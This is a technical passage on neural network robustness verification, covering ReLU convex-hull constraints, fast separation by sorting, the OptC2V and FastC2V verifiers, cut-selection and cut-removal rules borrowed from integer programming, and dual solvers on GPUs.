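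No published verifier appears to test neuron groups with either program, although kPoly comes close. According to *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021), kPoly uses the cdd library to find the vertices of all the pieces and then to convert them into the faces of the hull. A lazy version could stop after finding the vertices and solve the small program whenever it had a solution to test.

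More recent methods don't use a separation step like this either. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* describes earlier approaches as computing constraints for every neuron, solving mixed-integer programs, or relying on branching already done. Its method fixes each constraint's coefficients in advance in a simple pattern, so they don't depend on which false solution the verifier needs to exclude. It uses optimisation only to tighten the limit.

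The lack of interest may be reasonable for groups of three. PRIMA processed about 360 such groups per image on the 5×100 network, so testing them all would require solving up to 360 small linear programs per round, whereas a scan needs 96,000 multiplications. The verifier could skip any group whose inputs lie in the octahedron and whose outputs are all correct, because such a point is already in one of the pieces. Using exact hulls also verified no more images than using PRIMA's approximate ones in the earlier comparison. The small program is more useful for larger groups, which have many faces that take a lot of computation to find.

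Integer programmers already do something similar with "local cuts". *Learning Cuts via Enumeration Oracles* (2023) explains that these methods look for unknown faces of a hull in fewer dimensions, then extend them to the full problem. The second step would be trivial for a neuron group, because an inequality over its six or eight variables is already valid in the full program.

### A formula for the multi-input constraints

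Multi-input constraints have enough structure that the verifier can find a violated one without a list or a second linear program. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe these constraints without the on-off variable z of the earlier formula. As before, the neuron computes y = max(0, w₁a₁ + … + wₘaₘ + b) from the preceding outputs, and Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the lower and upper limits of aᵢ, swapped if wᵢ is negative. Setting aᵢ to Lᵢ therefore makes the neuron's input x as low as aᵢ can make it, and setting aᵢ to Uᵢ makes x as high as aᵢ can make it. Inputs with zero weight can be ignored.

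For a subset S of the inputs, let g(S) be the value of x when the inputs in S are at Lᵢ and all the others are at Uᵢ:

g(S) = b + Σ wᵢLᵢ + Σ wᵢUᵢ,

where the first sum runs over S and the second over the rest. For the empty set, g is the highest value that x can reach, and moving an input into S lowers it. Now take a set S with g(S) ≥ 0 and one more input h that would make the value negative if it joined S. Each such pair gives a constraint:

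y ≤ Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − Lᵢ) + g(S)(aₕ − Lₕ)/(Uₕ − Lₕ),

with the sum over S. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved that these constraints, with y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and the limits on the inputs, describe the neuron's exact convex hull when the verifier knows only a separate range for each input.

The true output is a convex function of the inputs and the right side is linear, so the true output minus the right side is largest at a corner of the box, where every aᵢ equals Lᵢ or Uᵢ. The constraint is therefore valid if it holds at every corner. At a corner, no term on the right is negative, which covers the case y = 0. If the neuron is active, moving every input outside S, except h, to Uᵢ can only raise x and leaves the right side unchanged. After this change, if aₕ = Uₕ, x equals the right side. If aₕ = Lₕ, x is lower, because putting h at its lower end makes g negative.

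The number of these constraints depends heavily on the weights and on b. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs between 0 and 1, all with weight 1. If b = −1/2, S must contain 99 inputs and h is the remaining one, so there are 100 constraints. If b = −50, S can be any set of 50 inputs and h any of the other 50, so there are about 5 × 10³⁰ constraints. These are the smallest and largest numbers possible for 100 inputs with nonzero weights.

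### Finding the most violated one by sorting

To test a solution, the verifier has to find the pair S and h with the lowest right side. It first calculates how far each input is along its range:

ρᵢ = (aᵢ − Lᵢ)/(Uᵢ − Lᵢ)

A value of 0 means that the input is at the end that makes x lowest, and 1 means the opposite end. The verifier then:

1. sorts the inputs by ρᵢ, lowest first;
2. moves them into S in that order for as long as g(S) stays at or above zero;
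3. takes as h the first input that would make g negative;
4. compares the solution's y with the right side of the resulting constraint.

If y is larger than the upper bound this constraint gives, the constraint is the most violated one in the family. Otherwise, the solution satisfies every constraint in the family, even if there are 10³⁰ of them.

The method works because choosing S and h amounts to a knapsack problem. Moving input i into S lowers g by sᵢ = wᵢ(Uᵢ − Lᵢ), and the right side of the constraint is the sum of sᵢρᵢ over S, plus g(S)ρₕ. This is a weighted sum of ρ values in which the weights add up to g(∅). Each input can have a weight of up to sᵢ, and h gets the remaining weight. The sum is smallest when weight goes to the inputs with the lowest ρᵢ first, which is what the sorted order does.

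The toy network's first neuron shows the procedure on a small scale. Write it as y = max(0, a₁ + a₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. At a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1, its input x is 0, so the true output is 0, but the triangle allows y = 1. Here ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, so the verifier considers the second input first. With both inputs at their upper limits, g is 2. Moving the second into S lowers it to 0, which is still allowed, and moving the first as well would lower it to −2. So S contains only the second input, h is the first, and g(S) = 0. The constraint is

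y ≤ a₂ + 1,

which forces y to be 0 at this point. It is the inequality y₁ ≤ 1 + q from the first section, and the verifier has now found it without having to guess.

The triangle's error grows with the number of inputs. Anderson and colleagues consider a neuron that adds up n inputs, each ranging from −γ to γ, at a point where half the inputs are γ and half are −γ. The true output is 0, but the triangle allows outputs up to γn/2, which is 50 for 100 inputs between −1 and 1. In that case, the sorting procedure puts the 50 inputs at −1 into S, and the right side of the resulting constraint is 0.

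Sorting n inputs takes time proportional to n log n. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also prove that linear time is enough, because the verifier needs only the set of inputs that come before h, not their full order, and it can find h as a weighted median. An algorithm of this type splits the inputs around a middle value of ρ, determines which half contains h, and repeats the search in that half. The successive steps handle about n, n/2, n/4 inputs and so on, which adds up to less than 2n. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used the simpler sorting version in their experiments.

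### The earlier rule with an on-off variable

Two years earlier, Anderson and colleagues gave a rule that needs no sorting. In their formula from the first section, input i adds wᵢ(aᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − z)) to the right side if it is in the subset S and wᵢUᵢz if it is not. The verifier can choose the smaller term for each input separately, so one pass over the inputs finds the most violated constraint.

Under both rules, S contains the inputs whose ρᵢ is below a threshold. When the solution includes a value of z, that value is the threshold, because the first option is smaller exactly when ρᵢ < z. Without z, the verifier finds the threshold by sorting. In the two-input example, y = 1 is possible only if z = 1/2. The input with ρ = 0 is below this threshold and the one with ρ = 1 is above it, so the constraint is again y ≤ a₂ + 1.

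Both families describe the same region once z is eliminated. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prefer the version without z because it has one fewer variable per neuron and also suits methods that do not use a linear program. De Palma and colleagues use the version with z in their dual solvers for GPUs.

Anderson and colleagues also tested a linear program that avoids separation. It represents the whole family with a modest number of constraints by giving every neuron its own copy of the variables for its inputs. On a network with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, Gurobi could not solve this program for any of 100 test problems within 30 minutes. The ordinary linear program took about 3 seconds and gave an average bound of 302. With a few rounds of separated constraints, the average bound fell to 255 in about 8 seconds. Gurobi's own general-purpose constraints lowered it to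 247 but took more than 10 minutes. None of these averages is near the zero needed for a proof, so the experiment shows how quickly separation improves a bound rather than how many properties it can prove.

*Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) notes that even with a fast rule for finding violated constraints, the method as a whole can still require significant computation on practical problems. As an example, it cites Botoeva and colleagues, who balanced computation against tightness by adding the constraints at fewer than 0.025% of the cases in branch and bound.

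### What the formula leaves out

The closed-form rules find only multi-input constraints, so they cannot produce the multi-neuron constraints that kPoly and PRIMA compute. In general, neither kind of constraint replaces the other.

A comparable formula for several neurons exists only in special cases. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) describes the hull of certain pairs of neurons in a network with one hidden layer, assuming that each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other. In the fully connected networks considered here, all neurons in a layer share the same inputs.

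The formula also leaves out anything the verifier has established about the inputs beyond their separate ranges. Suppose a neuron computes y = max(0, x), where x = a₁ + a₂ − 0.5 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and an earlier analysis has shown that a₁ + a₂ never exceeds 1. At a₁ = a₂ = 0.5, the formula's constraints allow y = 0.75. The triangle relaxation can use the earlier result to limit x to at most 0.5, and then allows only the true value, y = 0.5. De Palma and colleagues found that leaving out such limits on x can make the supposedly tighter relaxation looser than the triangle. A verifier should therefore keep the triangle relaxation and add the multi-input constraints to it.

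### OptC2V and FastC2V

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested their family of constraints in 2020 with two verifiers. OptC2V, which runs the three rounds described in the previous section, adds a constraint only if the violation exceeds 10⁻⁵. The 6×100 network has 500 hidden neurons, so with at most one constraint per neuron in each round, the final program gains at most 1,500 constraints. OptC2V also bounds each neuron this way, layer by layer, and discards the added constraints after computing each bound.

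FastC2V does not use a linear programming solver. It builds on DeepPoly, which keeps one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron's output. To bound the network's output, DeepPoly works backwards, replacing each neuron with its upper bound if its coefficient is positive and with its lower bound otherwise. It ends with a linear function of the network's input, which is easy to maximise over a box. FastC2V then works forwards from the maximising input, giving each neuron the value of whichever bound the backward pass used. These values form a complete solution, which FastC2V checks against the multi-input constraints. If a neuron violates any of them, FastC2V replaces that neuron's upper bound with the most violated one. It then repeats the backward pass.

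Tjandraatmadja and colleagues work through an example, given here with new variable names. The inputs p and q lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes

y₁ = max(0, −p + q + 1)

y₂ = max(0, −p + 0.5)

y₃ = max(0, −1.5y₁ + y₂ + 0.5)

with output 1 + y₂ + y₃. DeepPoly's bound is 4, at p = q = −1. The forward pass gives y₁ = 1, y₂ = 1.5 and y₃ = 1.5, although the true value of y₃ would be 0.5.

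Interval arithmetic gives the ranges 0 to 3 for y₁ and 0 to 1.5 for y₂. Because the weight of y₁ is negative, its range is measured from 3 down to 0, and y₁ = 1 is two-thirds of the way along. The value of y₂ is at the top of its range, so y₁ comes first in the order. Moving y₁ into S would lower g from 2 to −2.5, so S stays empty and h is y₁. The resulting constraint is y₃ ≤ 2 − (2/3)y₁, which limits y₃ to 4/3 when y₁ = 1. Swapping it in lowers the output bound from 4 to 23/6 (about 3.83). The true maximum is 3, so most of the gap remains.

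FastC2V swaps constraints instead of adding them as the loop does, so it loses the loop's guarantee that the bound never gets worse. The new upper bound may be tighter at the current solution but looser elsewhere. FastC2V therefore keeps the better of the old and new bounds. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found that repeating the swap did not help further, possibly for the same reason, and used a single iteration.

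The table extends the earlier comparison on the 6×100 network to all seven networks tested. It gives the number of images proved robust and the average time per image.

| Network | Triangle program | OptC2V | OptC2V slowdown | FastC2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 201 (50.5 s) | 429 (136.7 s) | 2.7× | 279 (8.7 s) |
| MNIST 9×100 | 223 (385.6 s) | 384 (759.4 s) | 2.0× | 269 (19.3 s) |
| MNIST 6×200 | 344 (218.2 s) | 601 (402.8 s) | 1.8× | 477 (25.2 s) |
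| MNIST 9×200 | 307 (2,824.7 s) | 528 (3,450.7 s) | 1.2× | 392 (57.2 s) |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 242 (23.1 s) | 436 (55.4 s) | 2.4× | 274 (5.3 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 743 (24.9 s) | 771 (102.0 s) | 4.1× | 691 (16.3 s) |
| CIFAR ConvSmall | 373 (38.1 s) | 398 (104.8 s) | 2.8× | 390 (15.3 s) |

On 6×100, OptC2V more than doubled the number of proofs but took 2.7 times as long. FastC2V verified fewer images than OptC2V, but it verified more than the triangle program on six of the seven networks and was always faster. One well-chosen upper bound per neuron apparently helped more than solving the triangle relaxation exactly.

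The paper's text gives OptC2V's slowdown as roughly 1.2 to 2.7 times, but its timings for ConvBig show about 4 times. OptC2V also had less to gain on ConvBig, because the network was trained to be easy to verify. The triangle program had already proved 743 of at most 831 images, and the extra rounds proved 28 more.

Müller and colleagues later compared PRIMA with OptC2V's published results. On the same 6×100 network, which they call 5×100 because it has only five hidden layers, PRIMA verified 510 images in an average of 159 seconds, while OptC2V verified 429 in an average of 137 seconds. This comparison does not settle whether eager or lazy addition is better, because PRIMA used a different pool of constraints and extra computations to tighten the neurons' ranges, and the timings come from different machines.

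OptC2V's count may also understate what its constraints can do, since it stops after three rounds. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that, if the weights are rational numbers, fast separation lets a verifier compute the full bound in polynomial time, even though the full program has exponentially many constraints. However, their proof relies on the ellipsoid method, while OptC2V uses dual simplex, which has no polynomial-time guarantee.

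## Deciding which violated constraints to add and which to drop

A solution can violate many candidate constraints at once, and adding all of them may bring back the large program that lazy addition is meant to avoid. OptC2V adds the most violated constraint for each neuron. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues did not compare this rule with others, but they note that managing the inequalities more carefully could control the solving time. Most research on this choice comes from integer programming, where added constraints are called cuts.

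### Violated constraints that do not lower the bound

The three-neuron example shows why violation alone is a poor guide. With the affine equations substituted away, its three candidates are

A: 2y₁ + 2y₂ − 2u ≤ 2

B: 2y₁ − 2y₃ − v ≤ 1

C: 2y₂ − 2y₃ + v ≤ 1

Suppose the verifier maximises y₁ alone. The triangle gives y₁ ≤ 1 + (u + v)/2 ≤ 2, and the network reaches 2 at u = v = 1, so the first bound is already exact. Because y₂ is not in the objective, the solver can return any value that the triangle for that neuron allows at this point, from 0 to 1. If it returns y₂ = 1, the left side of A is 4, twice its limit. Adding A forces y₂ to 0 but leaves the bound at 2.

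Now let the objective be y₁ − y₃. The triangles give a bound of 1.5, reached at u = 0, v = 1, y₁ = 1.5 and y₃ = 0. The true maximum is 1, because adding v to a ReLU's input raises its output by at most 1. Suppose the solver returns y₂ = 0, the correct output for x₂ = −1. The solution then exceeds the limits of A and B by 1 each and satisfies C. Adding B gives y₁ − y₃ ≤ (1 + v)/2 ≤ 1. Adding A gives y₁ ≤ 1 + u, and since y₃ ≥ u, again y₁ − y₃ ≤ 1. Either constraint alone lowers the bound to the true maximum, so adding the other does not improve it.

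The solver could just as well return y₂ = 0.5, the top of that neuron's triangle at x₂ = −1. This solution violates all three candidates, A by 2 and B and C by 1 each. Although B and C are equally violated, adding B tightens the bound, while adding C only pushes y₂ back to 0 and leaves the bound at 1.5. The criteria below are all ways of guessing which constraints will tighten the bound before solving the program again, and this solution is a convenient test for them.

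### Violation, distance and angle

A candidate constraint has the form a·t ≤ b, the current solution is t\*, and the objective is c·t. The simplest score is the raw violation, a·t\* − b, which the verifier has already computed during the scan. Its main weakness is that it depends on how the constraint is scaled. Wesselmann and Suhl (2012), in *Implementing cutting plane management and selection techniques*, point out that multiplying a constraint by k multiplies its violation by k. Dividing both sides by 2, for example, halves the score, although the constraint still excludes the same points.

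Dividing by the length of the coefficient vector removes this problem:

distance = (a·t\* − b)/‖a‖

This is the straight-line distance from the solution to the constraint's boundary, which integer programmers call efficacy. It takes almost no extra computation, since the verifier can store ‖a‖ with the constraint. *Branching via Cutting Plane Selection* (2023) describes it as the main selection criterion in most solvers. At the test solution, efficacy is 2/√12, or about 0.58, for A and 1/3 for both B and C, so it does not distinguish the useful B from the useless C.

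Distance also depends on which variables the program keeps. If the neuron inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ stay in the program, all three constraints have coefficient vectors of length √10, and A and B are equally distant from the solution with y₂ = 0. If the inputs are substituted out, B's distance is 0.33 and A's is 0.29. Wesselmann and Suhl give an example with a single equation, in which two cuts have distances of about 0.63 and 1.33 but lead to the same next solution. One remedy, which they take from Cook and colleagues, is to measure distance only along directions that the equations allow. In a verifier, the affine layers are equations of this kind.

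Ranking by distance can also put the weaker of two constraints first, which is a worse failure. Since y₂ cannot be negative, A implies the multi-input constraint y₁ ≤ 1 + u. At the solution with y₂ = 0, the distance is 0.29 for A and 0.35 for the weaker constraint. The y₂ term makes A stronger, but when y₂ = 0 it lengthens the coefficient vector without adding to the violation, so the distance is smaller. *Theoretical challenges towards cutting-plane selection* (Dey and Molinaro, 2018) describes the same defect. According to *Cutting Plane Selection with Analytic Centers and Multiregression* (2022), distance avoids this defect when the nearest point on the constraint's boundary is feasible in the linear program, but most real instances don't meet that condition. Here the nearest point on A's boundary has a negative y₂, so it is infeasible.

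Neither score takes the objective into account. The angle to the objective does, through its cosine:

a·c/(‖a‖‖c‖)

A value of 1 means that the constraint directly limits the objective. The verifier can compute the value once per objective because it does not depend on the current solution, but for the same reason it is a poor predictor of what effect the constraint will have next. In the test, the values are 0.94 for B, 0.47 for C and 0.41 for A, so the useless constraint ranks above a useful one.

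Wesselmann and Suhl also multiply distance and angle together to estimate the improvement in the bound:

(a·c)(a·t\* − b)/‖a‖²

The formula assumes that the next solution will be the nearest point on the constraint's boundary. It gives 0.44 for B, 0.33 for A and 0.22 for C, which is a sensible order, but the numbers are unreliable. When the verifier maximises y₁ and the solver returns y₂ = 1, the formula predicts that A will lower the bound by 1/3, but the bound does not change.

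### Estimating and measuring the gain

The multipliers from the last solve give an estimate that never promises too much. Let the constraints in the current basis be aᵢ·t ≤ bᵢ, with multipliers λᵢ. The candidate's coefficients can be written as a weighted sum of theirs, a = Σ rᵢaᵢ. Now give the candidate a multiplier θ and reduce each λᵢ by θrᵢ. The weighted left sides still add up to the objective, so the multipliers are still a proof as long as none becomes negative. All the basis constraints hold with equality at t\*, so the bound falls by θ times the violation. The largest θ allowed gives

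gain from one dual simplex step = (a·t\* − b) × min λᵢ/rᵢ,

where the minimum runs over the constraints with rᵢ > 0. Further steps can only lower the bound more, so the true gain is at least this large. The verifier has to solve one system of linear equations per candidate to find the rᵢ, but it can reuse the factorisation that the solver already has.

In the current proof for y₁ − y₃, the upper side of the triangle for y₁ has multiplier 1, and v ≤ 1, y₃ ≥ 0 and y₃ ≥ u each have multiplier 1/2. B's coefficients are the sum of twice the triangle side's coefficients and the coefficients of the two limits on y₃. θ can therefore reach 1/2, and since the solution violates B by 1, the bound falls by 1/2, which is the entire gap.

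A's coefficients are twice those of the upper side for y₁ plus twice those of the upper side for y₂. The side for y₂ is in the basis at the test solution, but its multiplier is zero, so θ cannot increase and the estimated gain is 0. The true gain is 1/2. If the solver had returned y₂ = 0, the basis would have been different and the same calculation would have given 1/2. A low estimate can therefore result from the basis the solver stopped at, so it is not a safe reason to discard a constraint permanently.

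The most direct method is to add each candidate on its own, solve the program again, and record the new bound.

| Criterion at the test solution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cosine of angle to objective | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Distance-and-angle estimate | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| One dual simplex step | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Trial re-solve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

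In *Learning to Cut by Looking Ahead*, Paulus, Zarpellon and colleagues (2022) tested trial re-solves on 510 problems from MIPLIB, a standard library of integer programs, adding one cut per round for 30 rounds. Choosing cuts by measured gain closed an average of 25% of the gap between the first bound and the true optimum, compared with about 15% for the default rule of SCIP, an open-source solver. It reached 15% after only five cuts. But each choice requires solving a separate linear program for every candidate, which they conclude takes too much computation to use in practice. With PRIMA's roughly 16,000 constraints for the 5×100 network, a single choice could require thousands of solves.

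A verifier that relies on measured gain can also overlook constraints that lower the bound only when added together. In the earlier example with the objective y₁ + y₂, adding just one of y₁ ≤ 1 + v and y₂ ≤ 1 − v leaves the bound at 3, so a verifier that accepted only constraints with a positive measured gain would reject both and stop at that bound.

Choosing the cuts with the largest immediate gain can be the wrong choice if branch and bound follows. Cheng and Basu (2026), in *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut*, construct integer programs in which a solver may add m cuts before it starts to branch. Choosing by distance leads to at most 2m + 1 cases, while choosing by gain leads to at least 1 + 6(2^⌊m/9⌋ − 1). For m = 90, these bounds are 181 and 6,139. The examples are worst cases unrelated to neural networks, so they show that choosing by gain is not guaranteed to work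 better, but not how often a verifier would run into the problem.

### Avoiding constraints that do the same job

Scoring each candidate separately can produce a batch of near-copies. The usual remedy is to measure the similarity of two constraints by the cosine of the angle between their coefficient vectors:

|a·a′|/(‖a‖‖a′‖)

SCIP picks the highest-scoring constraint, discards the remaining ones that are too similar to it, and repeats until it reaches a limit (Turner, Koch and colleagues, 2022, *Adaptive Cut Selection in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*). Comparing every pair of 16,000 constraints would take about 128 million dot products, one per pair, so it makes sense to score first and compare each constraint only with those already chosen.

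Cutoffs for how similar two constraints may be vary widely. Wesselmann and Suhl used 0.1, with an exception for constraints that score nearly as well as the best. *Interpretable Cutting Plane Selection for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming Using Genetic Programming* (Maudet, Da Cunha and Danoy, 2026) uses 0.9. The cosine for A and B is 0.38, so the two settings treat the pair differently. For the objective y₁ − y₃, the verifier needs only one of them, but the cosine does not reflect this because it does not involve the objective. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024) documents an optional selector that comes closer to testing for redundancy. It can rescore the remaining cuts after each choice and require a minimum improvement in distance over the previous cut.

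Near-duplicate cuts are common in integer programming. Wesselmann and Suhl's solver generates one family of cuts from many overlapping combinations of constraints, and they found that about 30% of these cuts were too similar to better ones in the same family. PRIMA's neuron groups also overlap, so the same constraint on two neurons can appear in several groups of three.

### How the criteria perform in practice

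Wesselmann and Suhl compared the criteria on 143 integer programs with their own solver, MOPS. The table gives average changes relative to adding every generated cut.

| Criterion | Solving time | Cases in branch and bound | Cuts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | −16% | +45% | −87% |
| Distance | −27% | +26% | −89% |
| Distance, respecting variable limits | −28% | +16% | −88% |
| Angle to objective | −1% | +102% | −93% |
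| Distance-and-angle estimate | −23% | +40% | −92% |

Dropping most of the cuts weakened the bounds, so the solver had to examine more cases. It still finished sooner under every criterion in the table because each linear program was smaller. Choosing cuts by angle alone saved almost no time and doubled the number of cases. The time savings may not carry over to a verifier that solves only one linear program per property, because it has no later cases in which to recover the time spent choosing cuts.

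SCIP combines four measures in a weighted sum. According to Turner and colleagues, version 8.0 by default gives weight 1 to distance, 0.1 to the angle, 0.1 to the share of a cut's variables that must be whole numbers, and 0 to distance in the direction of the best known whole-number solution. The share of whole-number variables is always zero in a purely linear program. With these weights, the test solution gives scores of 0.62 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.38 for C. B ranks ahead of C because of the small weight on the angle.

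Turner and colleagues also tested this rule on verification problems, using the exact encoding with integer variables. They ran 50 rounds of up to 10 cuts on each of the 231 problems left after removing unsuitable cases. When they tried all the weights on each problem and picked the best afterwards, the gap between the upper and lower bounds narrowed by a median of 8.3% compared with SCIP's defaults. A single tuned set of weights, with 63% on distance and none on the angle, did slightly worse than the defaults on the test problems. They also trained a neural network to choose weights for each problem, but it output nearly the same weights every time.

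Distance therefore seems a reasonable default for verification, with the angle as an optional extra. But the evidence is indirect, because the candidates were SCIP's general-purpose cuts rather than multi-neuron or multi-input constraints. *DHEvo* (2025), a study of learned search heuristics, found that both of its performance measures for SCIP on 100 verification problems were nearly five times lower (better) with cut selection on than off, but it did not compare selection rules.

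Other researchers train a model to do the scoring. Paulus and colleagues trained a neural network, NeuralCut, to imitate trial re-solves with less computation. They also ran it inside a solver on verification problems and regard the results as further support for the method. In *Collab-Solver* (2025), one network chooses what share of the cuts to add and another chooses which ones. *Learning to Cut* (2026) trains a network to score the constraints that arise when a solver breaks a large problem into smaller ones.

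Maudet and colleagues instead search for a short, readable formula. For one class of production-planning problems, the formula ranks cuts with few variables and a large distance higher. Across seven classes of integer programs, their method took an average of 156 seconds per problem, compared with 165 for SCIP's default rule, 331 with no cuts, and 392 for HEM, an earlier method based on neural networks. With formulas trained on a different class, the average rose to 385 seconds. None of the seven classes came from verification, so a verifier would probably need a formula trained on verification problems to get even the small improvement over SCIP's default rule.

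### How many to add in each round

The verifier also has to decide how many of the ranked constraints to add in each round. Adding only the best one keeps the program small but makes the loop slow. If a proof needs 200 multi-neuron constraints, it takes at least 200 rounds. Dey and Molinaro report that most integer programming solvers worked this way and made very poor progress until the 1990s, when Balas and colleagues showed that adding many cuts per round worked much better.

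At the other extreme, the verifier can add every violated candidate. This usually takes fewer rounds, but the first round may add a large part of the pool. A compromise is to add only the best constraint for each neuron, as OptC2V does, or for each group of neurons. On the 5×100 network, adding one constraint per group limits each round to about 360 new constraints from a pool of 16,000. It also spreads the additions across the network, so that a few badly approximated neurons do not fill the whole batch.

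The best number of cuts to add per round varies a lot between problems. Maudet and colleagues tried fixed limits from 5 to 70 on three classes of integer programs. About 5 was best for network-flow problems, 20 to 30 for a class of logic problems, and 50 to 70 for a problem of selecting points in a graph. On the last class, SCIP was nearly five times slower with its default rule than with no cuts. Their own method has no fixed limit and adds only the cuts ranked above a sharp drop in the scores. Wesselmann and Suhl found that they needed no further limit once they had removed similar cuts.

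The number of nonzero coefficients matters as well as the number of constraints, because solvers are faster when most coefficients are zero. Dey and Molinaro describe an experiment in which making nine constraints artificially dense increased the solving time by about 25%. A constraint on three neurons has at most six nonzero coefficients if the neuron inputs remain as variables, but substituting them away in the first layer of an MNIST network could raise this to 787. The verifier should therefore keep the neuron inputs in the program, even if it calculates distances without them. A multi-input constraint has no such short form, and in the first layer it can involve all 784 pixels.

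### Violation tolerances

Because of rounding, solvers accept solutions that violate constraints by up to a small tolerance. If the verifier's threshold for a violation is smaller than this tolerance, the verifier can find a constraint violated immediately after adding it, and may then add it again in every round. The threshold should therefore be somewhat larger than the solver's tolerance, with both measured on the same scale.

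A high threshold saves rounds but can leave out useful constraints. Suppose the verifier adds only constraints with a violation greater than 1, the objective is y₁ − y₃, and the solver returns y₂ = 0. The violations of A and B are exactly 1, so the loop stops with a bound of 1.5, although either constraint would have lowered it to 1. To avoid this, a verifier can start with a high threshold and reduce it later. MOPS first sets its threshold at half the score of the best available cut, capped at 0.01, and lowers it after two rounds in which no cut meets it.

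These thresholds affect only how tight the bound is. Rounding errors in a constraint's coefficients are more serious, because they can make the constraint exclude true behaviours of the network. Dey and Molinaro note the same danger for cuts. A common precaution is to loosen each constraint's limit very slightly, which barely changes the bound of a linear program. However, Cheng and Basu construct a family of integer programs in which loosening the limits by an arbitrarily small amount can increase the smallest possible search from one case to exponentially many.

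### Dropping constraints without going in circles

Constraints that helped in early rounds can become useless later, and keeping them slows down every solve that follows. The verifier can identify them by their zero multipliers in the last solution. Slack constraints, whose left side is below the limit, always have a zero multiplier, and a constraint whose left side exactly equals its limit can also have one. Dropping a constraint with a zero multiplier leaves the bound unchanged, because the proof does not use it. MOPS removes slack constraints from the linear program and deletes cuts from its pool if it has not selected them for three rounds.

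A dropped constraint may be needed again immediately. Suppose the objective is y₁ + y₂, with the same pair of constraints. After the verifier adds y₂ ≤ 1 − v, the solver moves to v = −1, where that constraint has a zero multiplier. If the verifier then drops it and adds y₁ ≤ 1 + v, the solver can move back to v = 1, where the new constraint also has a zero multiplier. The verifier then swaps the two again, and the loop can continue forever with the bound stuck at 3.

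Dropping only slack constraints would prevent this cycle, because each constraint holds with equality at the solution where its multiplier is zero. It would not prevent all cycles. If both limits were looser by 1/4, each constraint would be slack at that solution and the same cycle could occur, although enforcing both constraints together would still lower the bound to 2.5.

The standard safeguard is to drop constraints only when the bound has strictly fallen since the last removal. Neither adding constraints nor removing those with zero multipliers can raise the bound, so each removal happens at a lower bound than the one before. A finite pool has finitely many subsets, each with one bound, so the removals eventually stop. The loop then only adds constraints and ends at the full bound as before. For this to work, the verifier must return dropped constraints to the pool, so that it can find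 them again if a later solution violates them.

The verifier should also require the bound to fall by more than the rounding error, so that numerical noise does not count as progress. It can wait to drop a constraint until its multiplier has been zero for several rounds, or permanently keep any constraint it has had to add twice. MOPS instead does not return removed constraints to its pool. This stops it from repeatedly adding and dropping the same stored constraints, but it can lose one that would have been useful later. MOPS also stops generating cuts when the bound no longer improves, or after a maximum number of rounds, typically twenty. In the example above, stopping at the first round without improvement would leave the bound at 3, one round before it could have fallen to 2.

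There is less research on removing constraints than on adding them. *Learning to Remove Cuts in Integer Linear Programming* (2024) is presented as the first study of learned removal rules for cutting planes. OptC2V runs only three rounds per bound, so it has little need for such a rule.

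## Adding constraints in dual solvers on graphics processors

The simplex method exchanges one constraint at a time, and each exchange depends on the one before, so it gains little from a graphics processor (GPU), which is fast only when doing thousands of similar calculations at once. Verifiers for larger networks mostly use gradient steps instead, which change all the multipliers slightly at each step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, put the speedup from such specialised methods at two to three orders of magnitude over an off-the-shelf solver, especially on large networks.

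### Why any non-negative multipliers will do

In the weak-duality argument for the basic loop, the weighted constraints had to add up exactly to the objective. Gradient steps would keep breaking that condition. Dual solvers avoid it with a function called the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint's slack to the objective, weighted by the constraint's multiplier:

L(t, λ) = c·t + Σ λᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ·t)

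For every true behaviour of the network, the slacks are zero or positive, so L is at least as large as the objective for any non-negative multipliers. The maximum of L over any region that contains all the true behaviours is therefore an upper bound on the objective over those behaviours.

The solver takes this maximum over a box, in which each variable is limited only by its own range. After the solver collects the terms, each variable has one coefficient. The solver sets each variable to the top of its range if the coefficient is positive and to the bottom if it is negative, without considering any other variable.

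In the three-neuron example with the objective y₁ + y₂, the upper sides of the first two triangles are y₁ ≤ 1 + (u + v)/2 and y₂ ≤ 1 + (u − v)/2. If both have the same multiplier λ and all other multipliers are zero, then

L = 2λ + λu + (1 − λ)(y₁ + y₂).

The two outputs lie between 0 and 2, and u is at most 1. The bound is 4 for λ = 0, 3.5 for λ = 1/2 and 3 for λ = 1. The bound of 3 is the exact optimum of the triangle program. For λ = 1.5 the bound is 4.5, which is valid but worse than using no constraints.

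To find better multipliers, the solver needs to know how the bound responds to each one. If t\* is the only point that maximises L, the slope of the bound with respect to λᵢ is bᵢ − aᵢ·t\*, the slack at that point. A step of size s downhill is then

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + s(aᵢ·t\* − bᵢ)).

A violated constraint gains weight and a slack one loses it, and the maximum with zero keeps the multipliers valid.

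Each step takes one pass backwards through the network to compute the coefficients and one pass forwards to compute the violations. Both passes use the same matrix operations that GPUs perform when training a network. De Palma and colleagues also compute bounds for all the neurons in a layer at once, and process hundreds of branch-and-bound cases at once.

### The Active Set algorithm

Leaving a constraint out of a program has the same effect as fixing its multiplier at zero. A dual solver can therefore add a constraint just by letting that constraint's multiplier change. The multiplier starts at zero, so the bound is the same as before, and the solver continues from where it was.

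De Palma and colleagues built a solver called Active Set on this idea, using the multi-input constraints as the pool. It works as follows:

1. Start with the triangle relaxation, in the version with the on-off variable z, and take several hundred gradient steps on its multipliers.
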